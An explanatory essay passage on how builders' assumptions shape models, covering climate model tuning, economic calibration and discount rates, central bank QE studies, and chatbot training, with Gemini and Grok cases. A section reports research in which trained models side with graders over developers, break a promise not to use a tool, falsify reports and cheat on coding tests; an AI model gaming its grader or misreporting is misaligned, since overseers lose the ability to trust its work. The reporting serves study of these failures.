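F is the forcing, the net heating from greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences, in watts per square metre. κ measures how fast the deep ocean takes up heat. λ, the feedback parameter from the Hamburg tests, is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more sensitive the model. Across climate models, κ ranges from about 0.5 to 1.2 and λ from −0.6 to −1.8.

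Greenhouse gas forcing is fairly well known, but aerosol cooling is not, so F is uncertain. Suppose two models both have κ = 0.8, but one has weak aerosol cooling and low sensitivity, while the other has strong aerosol cooling and high sensitivity. If doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre, a model's sensitivity is 3.7 divided by −λ.

| | Weak aerosol cooling | Strong aerosol cooling |
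|---|---|---|
| Forcing to date (F) | 1.7 | 1.275 |
| Feedback (λ) | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Past warming, F / (κ − λ) | 0.85 K | 0.85 K |
| Eventual warming from doubled CO2 | 3.1 K | 5.3 K |
| Near-term warming from 2 more watts of greenhouse forcing | 1.0 K | 1.3 K |

Total past warming alone cannot distinguish these models. Their projections of future warming differ because greenhouse gases continue to build up while countries cut aerosol pollution to protect health. If cleaner air removed the high-sensitivity model's extra 0.425 watts of aerosol cooling, that model would warm by roughly another 0.3 K.

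*Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) found that total human-caused forcing differed by a factor of two between climate models, and that the more sensitive models tended to have less of it. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold. Because weaker forcing offset higher sensitivity, the models' simulations of past warming were more alike than their sensitivities would suggest.

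A 2013 analysis by Piers Forster and colleagues found the pattern less evident in the later CMIP5 models, as Schmidt, Bader and colleagues note in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers* (2017). Schmidt and colleagues put the correlation between sensitivity and aerosol cooling at only 0.24 in CMIP3 and 0.19 in CMIP5, which they consider too low to show that modellers in general were trading one against the other. They also point out that any group of models that match past warming must show some trade-off, however they came to match it, and the formula confirms this. Kiehl's finding is therefore good evidence that agreement about past warming can hide disagreement about future warming, but much weaker evidence that modellers deliberately produced the agreement.

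CM3, a climate model built by the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in Princeton, warmed too little over the twentieth century because its aerosols had a strong cooling effect through clouds. After the laboratory had finalized the version it used for the CMIP5 model comparison, Golaz and colleagues experimented with the size at which cloud droplets begin to turn into rain. Hourdin and colleagues report that a smaller size gave more realistic warming, but that observations did not support a size that small, so matching the temperature record better would have meant representing clouds less accurately.

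Golaz and colleagues did not think CM3 was unusual. In a passage quoted in Science of Doom's *Models On and Off the Catwalk* (2017), they write that the model was not explicitly tuned to the temperature record and that uncertainties about clouds "permit a large range of solutions for the predicted warming". Balaji goes further in *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020), saying that modellers can tune the fit to twentieth-century temperatures up or down without contradicting what they know about individual processes. The droplet sizes in CM3 are a counterexample, at least for that setting, and they show that detailed cloud measurements can expose an error that the global average hides.

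The timing of the warming also limits how far errors can cancel. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a simple two-layer climate model to estimate that their 7 K version, with its forcing unchanged, would have warmed about 0.5 K more than the real planet. They could remove the excess by strengthening the aerosol cooling from about 0.65 to 1.5 watts per square metre, but then the simulated planet was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse warming continued to rise, so the two could not cancel in every decade. Several high-sensitivity models in CMIP6 were also too cold during this period.

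The timing of past warming is a useful check because matching the whole curve is much harder than matching a single total. But Mauritsen and Roeckner note that a stronger "pattern effect", in which the geography of ocean warming temporarily holds down the global average, could reduce past warming without spoiling its timing. If modellers begin tuning to the timing as well, it will stop being an independent check.

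### Can the same data tune a model and support it?

Philosophers have argued about this problem, which they call double-counting. John Worrall holds that scientists cannot use a fact to fix a free parameter in a theory and then count the same fact as support for the theory. They can use the fact to choose between versions of the theory, but only if they already accept the theory in general. On this view, the Hamburg team could use past warming to choose a setting for their model, but not also as evidence that the model's description of clouds was sound.

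Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl disagreed in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013), arguing that in Bayesian reasoning, which uses the likelihood ratios described earlier, tuning is itself a form of testing. If one setting reproduces the observed warming and another doesn't, the data support the first over the second, whether scientists call this tuning or confirmation. The same data can also favour one whole model over another.

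Suppose model A reproduces past warming with half of its plausible settings, and model B with only a tenth. Modellers then tune both until they match past warming. The match still favours A by five to one, because a good fit was more likely in advance if A was right. But someone who sees only the two finished models can't know this, because modellers rarely publish the settings that failed.

Mathias Frisch defended the modellers' caution in *Predictivism and old evidence* (2015). He argued for a weak form of predictivism, the view that a model can gain more support from predicting data successfully than from being adjusted to fit them, and he held that this applies to climate model tuning. Compensating errors are a good reason to agree with him. Tuning can make two faults in a model cancel out on the data used for tuning, but there is no particular reason to expect them to cancel out on other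 data.

These positions are closer than they look. Past warming is good evidence against the 7 K setting of the Hamburg model, provided the rest of the model is roughly right, and Worrall could accept that. It is poor evidence that the rest of the model is right, because the team could adjust cloud feedback in several ways and might have found a match even if the model represented clouds badly. Steele and Werndl's method would lead to the same conclusions if someone could estimate how often a flawed model can be tuned to match past warming, but nobody has a good estimate for a full climate model.

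### The modellers' defence

Many climate modellers say that critics exaggerate how much they tune to past warming. Isaac Held, of GFDL, told *Science* that "It's fair to say all models have tuned it", and the article said that nearly every model had been calibrated precisely to twentieth-century records. Schmidt replied in his RealClimate post that the CMIP5 models' warming from 1900 to 1999 ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C. That spread is far too wide for modellers across the field to have tuned precisely to one number, but it doesn't rule out looser tuning, or precise tuning at a few centres.

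Schmidt and colleagues also distinguish tuning toward a quantity from monitoring it. Modellers monitor many results that no single setting controls. If one leaves its expected range, they look for a cause, which may be a bug. This is sensible, but it means they scrutinize surprising results more than expected ones.

Schmidt and colleagues point out that tuning has never fixed some faults, such as a false second band of tropical rain in many models, and that improving one feature often makes another worse. A climate model has to match many observations at once, so it is harder to tune it toward a single desired answer than to tune a chatbot toward a desired opinion on a contested question.

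In a review that the journal published, the climate scientist Steven Sherwood asked whether any of the six US centres had ever discarded a working model because of its climate behaviour. Schmidt replied in *Response to reviewers* that the team knew of no workable version that a centre had discarded for any such reason, including its sensitivity. Yet the manuscript attached to the reply says that GFDL, while developing the atmosphere of its CM3 model, rejected configurations whose ratio of forcing to sensitivity was well below that of CM3's predecessor. GFDL used this ratio to anticipate how much the finished model would warm. Both statements can be true if an unfinished configuration is not a "workable version", but then outsiders can learn little about selection during development from the absence of discarded models.

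Sherwood was also concerned about aerosols. The US Department of Energy's group adjusted the effect of aerosols on clouds if it seemed too strong to fit the observed warming. NASA's Goddard Institute did not tune for sensitivity or past warming, but it had preset this effect at −1 watt per square metre for the year 2000 in its CMIP5 runs. The National Center for Atmospheric Research took its limit on aerosol cooling from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Sherwood thought this was probably the most important information in the paper, because the IPCC itself uses models as a source of evidence on aerosols. A model's results can therefore seem to confirm an expert estimate that was built into the model.

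He also wondered whether models might converge on whatever the modelling centres considered plausible, "even if it is wrong". Schmidt answered that there was no evidence of convergence beyond what shared physics would produce, and that models were becoming harder to steer as they grew more complex. He expected systematic experiments with many settings to make the results less prone to this kind of convergence.

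The editor who handled the paper gave his view in julesandjames' *Practice and philosophy of climate* (2017), a blog post. He was certain that modellers do not repeatedly simulate the twentieth century, changing parameters until the curve fits. But he had seen some groups run that simulation early, get a poor result and redesign part of the model. He preferred Held's account, in which the way modellers develop and evaluate a model builds some of the warming into it, though he thought "untuned" might be close enough to the truth for most purposes. Held's account also fits the survey and the Hamburg case best. Modellers' knowledge of the observed warming limits which models they keep, but does not determine exactly how much each one warms.

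### Handing the tuning to a computer

Manual tuning takes a lot of work. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery and automatic tuning* (2025) describes a recent example that involved 13 parameters and about 300 simulations. Before this tuning, the model could reach a reasonable energy balance only by absorbing too much sunlight and losing too much heat, two errors that cancelled out. Frédéric Hourdin's slides for *Reduction of systematic errors in climate models* list 2,400 simulations for the version of the Paris climate model used in CMIP6. After so many attempts, a good final score means less than it would on a first try.

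Automated methods search the settings systematically and leave a clearer record, but Hourdin and colleagues stress that people must still choose which observations to match and how much weight to give each. They warn that blindly trusting an automatic tool may be riskier than tuning by hand, because an expert might notice unphysical behaviour that the score doesn't capture.

Paul and Proistosescu (2026), in *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*, tested whether parameter values that make a model match observations well are the correct ones. They ran a model of a single column of air above the US Southern Great Plains with known values for 31 parameters and treated the output as observations. They then ran sets of 100 and 500 versions with other values and picked the version that best matched that output. They also trained an emulator, a fast statistical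 imitation of the model, and used it to search 10,000 more combinations.

The best matches were excellent, with errors close to zero for some measures of radiation, but most of the parameter settings that produced them were wrong. A parameter was typically off by about 30 to 40% of its possible range. Each search picked a different combination and got only two or three parameters right, apparently by luck. Using more model versions and longer records did not solve the problem. Tuning a real climate model to real data should be harder, because in this experiment the model's structure was perfect and the observations had no errors.

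Paul and Proistosescu got better results with a Bayesian method that estimates a range of plausible values for every parameter instead of choosing one best combination. (Another approach, history matching, only rules out parameter values that the observations contradict.) For the nine most influential parameters, the typical error fell to between 0.1 and 0.2. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the earlier figure also covered parameters that barely affect the output and that no method could recover. For one parameter, which controls how readily warm air starts to rise, the Bayesian method gave a narrow range of values far from the true one.

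## How prior assumptions enter economic models and findings

Economists also build models around numbers that nobody can measure directly, and they have no physical laws to narrow the choice. They often choose these numbers based on their own beliefs, including beliefs about how much future generations matter or whether their employer's policy worked.

### Calibrating a model economy

*Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1982) adapted a standard model of economic growth to explain business cycles, the swings of an economy around its long-run trend. In the model, households choose how much to work and save, firms turn labour and capital into goods, and technology improves at an unsteady pace. Economists could use it to estimate how much the post-war US economy would have fluctuated if changes in technology had been the only disturbance.

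The answer depends on the model's parameters, and economists set many of these by calibration. Browning, Hansen and Heckman (1999), in *Micro Data and General Equilibrium Models*, describe two sources for the values: long-run averages for the whole economy, and studies of individual people and firms. For example, a model might calculate output as

technology × K^(1 − θ) × H^θ,

where K is capital and H is hours worked. If workers receive 64% of national income on average, the economist sets θ to 0.64. Surveys of how people spend their time show what fraction of it the model's households should spend working. Neither number describes booms or recessions, so a model that matches both can still get the business cycle wrong. This makes calibration safer than tuning a model directly to the thing it is supposed to explain.

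In *The Computational Experiment*, Kydland and Prescott (1994) compare calibration to marking a thermometer at 0 in icy water and at 100 in boiling water. Kydland repeated the comparison in his 2004 Nobel lecture, saying that a model should give roughly correct answers to "questions whose answers we already know". But people trust a thermometer between those two marks because mercury expands almost evenly with heat. Economists have much weaker grounds for assuming that a model with the right long-run averages will also respond correctly to a shock.

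Kydland and Prescott had a rule against tuning toward a preferred result: "Model-economy selection should not depend on the answer provided." When they let people's past leisure affect how much they enjoy leisure now, the share of US fluctuations that technology could explain rose from 55% to nearly 70%. They followed their rule and kept the lower figure because established theory did not yet support the change. The rule protects against choosing a model for its answer, but it gives established theory a great deal of influence. Their account of later work shows how much the answer depended on assumptions about labour alone.

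| Assumption about work | Variance in US output explained by technology |
|---|---|
| Only hours per worker change | 55% |
| Only hours per worker change, and past leisure matters | nearly 70% |
| Only the number of workers changes | about 100% |
| Both can change, and moving workers in and out of jobs is free | about 90% |
| Both can change, and moving workers is costly | 70% |

Kydland and Prescott preferred the last version with good reason, since they had calibrated it to match how much each kind of change contributes in US data. They also report that altering the model in several other ways barely affected the estimate.

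Critics of Kydland and Prescott's model objected that productivity and hours worked rise and fall almost perfectly together in it, while in US data the correlation is about zero. Kydland and Prescott replied that theory predicts a correlation near zero if technology causes 70% of the fluctuations and unrelated shocks cause the rest, and they counted the mismatch in their favour. The mismatch need not refute the 70% estimate, but their reply adds little support for it because it relies on shocks that the model leaves out.

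### The dispute over borrowed numbers

In *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*, Hansen and Heckman (1996) doubted that economists had a ready supply of estimates from studies of individuals to put into models of whole economies. A study might measure how employed men change their hours when pay rises, but a model with one typical household needs a number that also accounts for people whom higher pay draws into work. Browning and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between the two sorts of model a "discordance". Hansen and Heckman wanted modellers to report routinely how uncertain their parameters are and how much the results change with the model's design.

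Economists can also estimate parameters statistically from the data the model is meant to explain. Sumru Altug did this for a very similar model in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) and got results that conflicted with Kydland and Prescott's. The model left much of the variation in investment in buildings and equipment unexplained. But it could produce much of the variation in hours without assuming that past leisure matters, which supports the simpler version that Kydland and Prescott later favoured.

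The calibrators' main defence is that every model is a simplification, so a statistical test with enough data will almost surely reject it. Kydland and Prescott therefore think economists should judge a model by whether it suits a particular question. They also concede that when plausible values of a parameter give very different answers, economists have to measure it better before they can trust the result. Hansen and Heckman wanted something similar, but readers can see how much the answers vary only if modellers publish the range.

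Economists calibrating a model sometimes make one part wrong on purpose so that another part comes out right. In a model by Ayşe İmrohoroğlu, households held money only as a cushion against swings in their income. With realistic swings, they would have held about half as much as real households, who also save for things like house deposits, so she exaggerated the swings until the holdings matched. Kydland and Prescott consider this reasonable for her question about monetary policy, as long as it doesn't matter why people hold money.

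They also describe a result of hers that suggests it does matter. She took data from her own model economy, where the true cost of inflation was known, and considered a different model in which people hold money to buy things. That model would grossly underestimate the cost if it were calibrated to those data.

Economists still choose which facts their models should match. According to Liu and Plagborg-Møller (2023), researchers had mostly calibrated newer models that allow for differences between households to a few facts "deemed important a priori".

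### Pricing damage a century away

Integrated assessment models combine simple models of the economy and the climate. Governments have used them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The model calculates how much the extra tonne warms the planet each year, converts the warming into lost income with a formula called a damage function, and converts the future losses into a single sum in today's money.

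Nobody has observed an economy in a world that is 6 °C warmer, so economists have to extrapolate the damage function, the formula that converts warming into lost output. In 2012 the economist Martin Weitzman compared the formula in DICE, William Nordhaus's model, with one of his own. At 3 °C of warming, DICE's formula gives a loss of about 2% of output and Weitzman's about 3%. At 6 °C, the losses are about 8% and 50%. Weitzman chose his formula to produce a loss of about 50% at 6 °C because he found the DICE figure implausibly low. Economists can't tell from the modest warming so far which formula is right.

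The discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one, can matter even more. At a yearly rate r, damage D that occurs t years from now has a present value of

D / (1 + r)^t.

At a discount rate of 1.4%, 1 trillion dollars of damage in 100 years is worth about 249 billion today. At 5%, it is worth about 7.6 billion, roughly 33 times less. Two economists who agree completely about the climate could therefore disagree about a programme that costs 100 billion dollars today and prevents the damage, because its benefits exceed its cost only at the lower rate.

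Economists often build the rate from a formula associated with Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η × g.

Here g is the expected growth in consumption per person, δ is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less simply because they live later, and η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. He thought it wrong to discount people's welfare for being born later, and kept δ above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus chose δ = 1.5% and η = 2 to fit the returns that investors actually earn. With growth of 1.75%, these values give a discount rate of 5%.

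Nordhaus's method calibrates δ and η to market returns, but those returns can't determine both values. With growth at 1.75%, δ = 0.1% and η = 2.8 also give 5%. If growth then fell to 0.5%, Nordhaus's pair would give a rate of 2.5%, making the trillion dollars worth about $85 billion, while the alternative would give 1.5%, making it worth about $226 billion. The two pairs also imply different moral judgments. A δ of 1.5% weights the welfare of someone living a century from now at less than a quarter of that of someone living today, while a δ of 0.1% weights it at about 90%. Using market returns to set government policy is also a moral choice, because people who aren't yet born don't take part in markets.

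Official estimates can depend heavily on the assumed discount rate. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at about $120 with a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. The agency published all three figures, but a reader who sees only the $190 might mistake it for a measurement.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in 2013 that economic models of climate change are "close to useless" for policy analysis. He later wrote that modellers have so much freedom in choosing inputs that they can get almost any result they want. He considered the damage functions made up and thought the models were no help in assessing the risk of catastrophe, which he saw as the most important factor. He worried most that their precise output gives policymakers a false impression of knowledge.

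John Weyant of Stanford, who spent decades comparing such models, defended them in 2017 as a way to work out the consequences of stated assumptions and compare policies. This is a good defence of publishing a model with its inputs and a range of outputs, but a much weaker one of publishing a single number. Pindyck suggested relying more on experts' opinions about extreme outcomes, but experts have assumptions too, and theirs are harder for outsiders to examine than a line of code. Pindyck is right about how far the results can move, though a modeller who wants an extreme result must choose inputs that other economists can see and criticise.

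### When central banks assess their own policy

In quantitative easing (QE), a central bank creates money to buy government bonds and other assets, hoping to lower long-term interest rates and encourage spending. In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and two colleagues (2021) asked whether central banks' own researchers find QE more effective than academics do. They collected 54 studies by 116 authors on the United States, Britain and the euro area. Two of the four worked at central banks themselves.

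Each result was scaled to purchases worth 1% of a country's annual output so that programmes of different sizes could be compared. Papers with at least one central bank author found an average peak rise in output of 0.28%, compared with 0.11% in the other papers. For prices, the figures were 0.24% and 0.05%. All the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. After adjustment for the country, the number of authors and their experience, the gap in the peak output effect between papers written entirely by central bankers and those written entirely by academics was 0.15 percentage points (p = 0.052).

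Central bankers were also more likely to use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which descend from Kydland and Prescott's and require many structural choices. But the gap remained when Fabo and colleagues adjusted for model type, and it was about the same among published papers alone.

They then looked at the central bank researchers' later careers. The 33 author-paper pairs in the sample were followed by 19 promotions and 4 demotions. Authors who reported larger effects on output did better, with a one-standard-deviation increase in the peak effect associated with a gain of about 0.6 of a rank, where a full rank is the step from economist to senior economist. However, the sample is tiny and includes only people with a recorded career change within five years. When people without one were added, the result was no longer statistically significant. Larger reported effects on inflation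 were not associated with better careers.

The heads of research at 24 central banks answered a survey about managers' involvement in research. Managers always reviewed draft papers at nine banks and often did so at another five. The head of research always had to approve papers for release at 16, and the bank's board was at least sometimes involved at eight. At 18 of the banks, management at least sometimes rejected papers because the results were "not robust or not significant". Such rejections could help explain why every central bank paper found a significant effect on output, even if no manager cared whether the paper made the bank look good. But the surveyed banks overlapped only modestly with those whose researchers wrote the 54 studies.

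Germany's Bundesbank is a natural comparison because its leaders publicly opposed QE. Its researchers found smaller effects on output than academics did, as one would expect if researchers lean toward their managers' views. But only two Bundesbank papers measured output, so this is very weak evidence. Fabo and colleagues say their evidence doesn't prove that central bank research is biased. People who believe in the power of policy may simply be more likely to join central banks, and academics face pressures of their own. Fernández Salguero (2025), in *An Analysis of Monetary Policy Evidence and Theory through Meta-Analyses*, reports that published effects of monetary policy differ systematically from those that remain after correcting for publication bias and differences in method. The academic papers are therefore not a neutral benchmark.

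### A few very large estimates

Weale and Wieladek (2022), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reproduced the gap but questioned whether it was typical. Both had worked at the Bank of England, and they disclosed that their own QE study was in the sample. Fabo and colleagues had used ordinary regression, which squares each error and so gives extreme results a lot of influence. The gap between the two groups' mean effects on output is 0.17 percentage points, but the gap between their medians is only 0.08, which suggests that extreme results account for part of the difference.

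When Weale and Wieladek used median regression, which limits the influence of extreme results, the estimated gaps in output and inflation effects fell by about half on average. Only two of the 24 estimates were significant at the 5% level, and neither included the full set of controls. With a method that discounts outliers more heavily, the gaps fell by about three-quarters and none were significant. The finding that central bankers describe their results in more positive language held under every method.

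Both sides overstate how secure the career result is in their summaries. Weale and Wieladek (2023) call it robust in a shorter version of their paper, but in their 2022 tables only one of 12 estimates was significant at the 5% level.

In a reply subtitled *Robust Evidence*, Fabo and colleagues (2023) argued that the extreme results are not mistakes and should not be discounted. The ten papers with the largest peak effects on output all had at least one central bank author, and the top five had all appeared in respectable journals. In speeches, leading central bankers, including Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, had cited several of the papers with large effects. Fabo and colleagues also found that central bank papers reported larger effects in 151 of 152 comparisons across the distribution of estimates, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

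The citations show that the papers were influential, but not that they were right, since central bankers have an obvious reason to cite evidence that their policy worked. The 152 comparisons all reuse the same data, as the versions in a specification curve do. Still, excluding the very large estimates would make it impossible to test whether central banks produce more of them.

Both papers appeared in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2024, and neither side has shown the other's calculations to be wrong. Central bank papers in this sample reported larger effects on average, and a few very large estimates account for much of the difference. It is uncertain whether a typical central bank paper differs from a typical academic one, and nobody has established why the averages differ. Weale and Wieladek call for more research.

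### Employers and moral judgements

In the immigration study, the suspected influence was the researchers' politics. At a central bank, the employer has a stake in the result. It can affect which findings the public sees by choosing topics, approving papers and promoting staff, without anyone altering a number. Fabo and colleagues compare this to drug testing by the companies that make the drugs, which know the product best but also profit from good results. An AI company that evaluates its own model is in a similar position, though outside researchers can at least check its findings by repeating the tests.

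Modellers can't check a discount rate against future observations, because no observation can establish how much a person born in 2126 ought to count in a decision made today. When a result depends on a judgement like that, modellers can show how the result changes with other defensible values and say who chose the value they used.

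## Training and instructing models toward answers developers judge right

Developers shape how a chatbot discusses abortion or the minimum wage through written guidelines, thousands of ratings, a scoring program and a system prompt. Companies usually publish only some of these. An economist has to write down a model's discount rate, so a critic can change it and run the model again, but a chatbot contains no such number for how it should discuss these subjects.

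### One round of training

Suppose people often ask a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and there are two accurate ways to answer. Framing A opens with the extra pay workers would get, and framing B opens with the jobs employers might cut. Before training, the model uses each about half the time.

A round of training usually starts with written guidelines on what a good answer looks like. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some character traits the company has trained its models to have since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could tell whether the model was conservative or liberal. Another is to describe different perspectives on controversial subjects, such as abortion rights, gun control and immigration, without taking sides. Whoever applies that guideline has to decide which other subjects are controversial. If the staff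 think economists have settled on an answer to the minimum wage question, they will train the model to give that answer.

The company then decides who will judge the model's answers. In 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It selected them partly by how often their ratings agreed with those of its own researchers. This is a sensible way to find careful workers, but it also favours people who share the researchers' tastes. Companies now often use an AI judge too, which follows instructions they wrote and may carry leanings from its own training.

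Next, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and the judges pick the best one. Staff choose the prompts and may collect more comparisons on subjects where the current answers bother them. A judge who considers job losses a minor risk may sincerely find framing A clearer and more helpful.

The company uses these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores any answer roughly as the judges would. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot toward answers that score well. Because the reward model also scores answers no judge has seen, a preference judges showed in answers about wages may carry over to answers about rents or taxes. Staff also decide how much this score counts relative to other scores.

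Finally, staff inspect the new model's answers. If some look wrong, they rewrite the guidelines, replace judges or collect more comparisons, and begin another round. They give most of this attention to answers that surprise them, so their beliefs about the minimum wage, for example, can shape the model even if nobody writes them down.

### How a 60% preference can become a 98% habit

The mathematics of a standard version of this process shows how strongly it can amplify a mild preference. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers assume that judges prefer A to B with probability

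P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between the scores matters, so equal scores give a probability of 50%. If judges choose framing A 60% of the time, its score is higher than the other framing's by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405.

Reinforcement learning then looks for a model with a high average score that still resembles the starting model. It maximises the average score minus β times a penalty, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting ones. (The penalty is the average of log(tuned probability / starting probability), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) A small β makes it cheap to move away. At the best trade-off, the log of that ratio equals r/β plus a constant for every answer, which gives

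tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β).

In the example, the starting model has even odds of using framing A, and β is 0.1. Tuning raises those odds to exp(0.405 / 0.1), or 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58 to 1. The tuned model therefore uses framing A about 98% of the time.

| Judges who choose A | Tuned model uses A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
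| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

If the model starts out equally likely to answer A or B and β = 1, its trained answers split the same way as the judges' choices. With β = 0.1, replacing judges who choose A 60% of the time with judges who choose it 45% of the time would cut the model's use of A from 98% to 12%. A difference of 15 percentage points between two groups of contractors, which few people would notice, would produce a difference between the two chatbots obvious to anyone who used both.

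The formula also gives the same result whether every judge slightly prefers A or 60% of them always choose it and 40% never do. In the second case, the model would almost never give the answer that 40% of the judges consider better. If the company then ran another round of tuning from the tuned model, with the same scores and the same β, the odds of framing A would rise to more than 3,000 to 1.

The example assumes that there are only two answers, that the reward model has learned the judges' preferences exactly, that training reaches the best trade-off, and that nothing else affects the score. Real answers also differ in length, accuracy and tone, and judges might prefer a third answer that covers both pay and jobs. A starting model that used framing A only 10% of the time would end up using it 86.5% of the time. Developers rarely publish their value of β or the scale of their scores. The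 98% therefore illustrates how the method can behave and is not an estimate for any product.

Fine-tuning a model toward a political position takes little effort. The researcher David Rozado did it with modest computing power and a small amount of custom training data, according to Mind Matters (2024).

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can earn a high score either by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the answers which the model did. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

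Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents said that a grader rewarded double quotation marks in computer code, while OpenAI's leadership wanted single ones. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. Both copies then did coding tasks whose instructions mentioned neither preference. If each copy used the style its documents said the grader rewarded, the model was following the grader over its developers. The researchers chose matters of style because neither option is more correct than the other.

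An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference, and it could not distinguish three test models that the researchers had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. The models seemed to infer that if one party wanted a style, the others did too. The new method mostly solved this problem by describing two parties with conflicting preferences. It identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models on all four sets of coding tasks, but on three of the sets the user-pleasing model appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but they looked for an explanation only after getting the disappointing result.

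They then applied the method to four copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose from the early copy to the late one. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

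A second experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then giving it a task that was possible only with the tool. After training on documents in which the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late copy broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. The early copy's rates were 40% and 24%. The late copy had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents' main effect on it was the drop to 9%. The model could keep its promise, and usually did when its training documents described a grader that rewarded doing so. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

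The method also worked on models the team had not built. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tests. The first, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The second, a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

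This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to side with its grader, but it comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the public never used these copies of o3. Højmark and colleagues also revised their documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable, so if the method found nothing in a new model, they could not tell whether the model or the recipe was the reason. They did not test political answers, but if a chatbot gave balanced political answers only because graders reward balance, a company that tested it with a similar grader would see excellent scores.

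### Gemini's pictures and Grok's instructions

Developers have applied these methods to contested political and historical subjects, sometimes with unwanted results. In February 2024, about three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people. Users had asked for Vikings and American Founding Fathers and received figures of the wrong race or sex. Writing for the company in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that staff had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for a picture of football players may well want to see a range. Staff had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became more cautious than they intended and refused some harmless requests.

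Google's tuning had a reasonable aim for one kind of request, but it also affected another. Anyone could recognise the mistake because portraits show what the Founding Fathers looked like. If a company tuned its answers about the minimum wage just as strongly toward one framing, each answer could still be accurate, and users would have no similar record to compare it with.

Outsiders can often see the instructions xAI gives Grok. In February 2025, users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that they didn't name Musk, according to PolitiFact. In May, an xAI employee changed the prompt of the Grok account on X without the required review. The Decoder reports that the employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok then repeated publicly. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, and Neowin describes xAI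 as the first leading AI company to do so.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. After Grok praised Hitler a few days later, the company apologised and withdrew the instruction. On 11 July it told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, dates the rule requiring "independent analysis" to 12 July and reproduces a cruder line from the same update, which told Grok never to "parrot the crap from context". On 15 July, xAI brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

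The New York Times test described earlier shows how such edits changed particular answers. Under its mid-May instructions, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". In June, Musk complained when Grok answered that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Under the instructions of 6 July, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Its answer on the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two on 11 July. The evidence about gender had not changed in those three days, so the change in instructions is by far the best explanation.

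Published instructions don't account for everything a model does. Grok 4, for example, tended to look up Musk's opinions. According to an xAI explanation quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had built it, so it looked for a view that would match the company's. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 prompt that let the model override a user's demand for a partisan reply and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". The prompt didn't specify which viewpoint that was, so the answer depended on the model's training.

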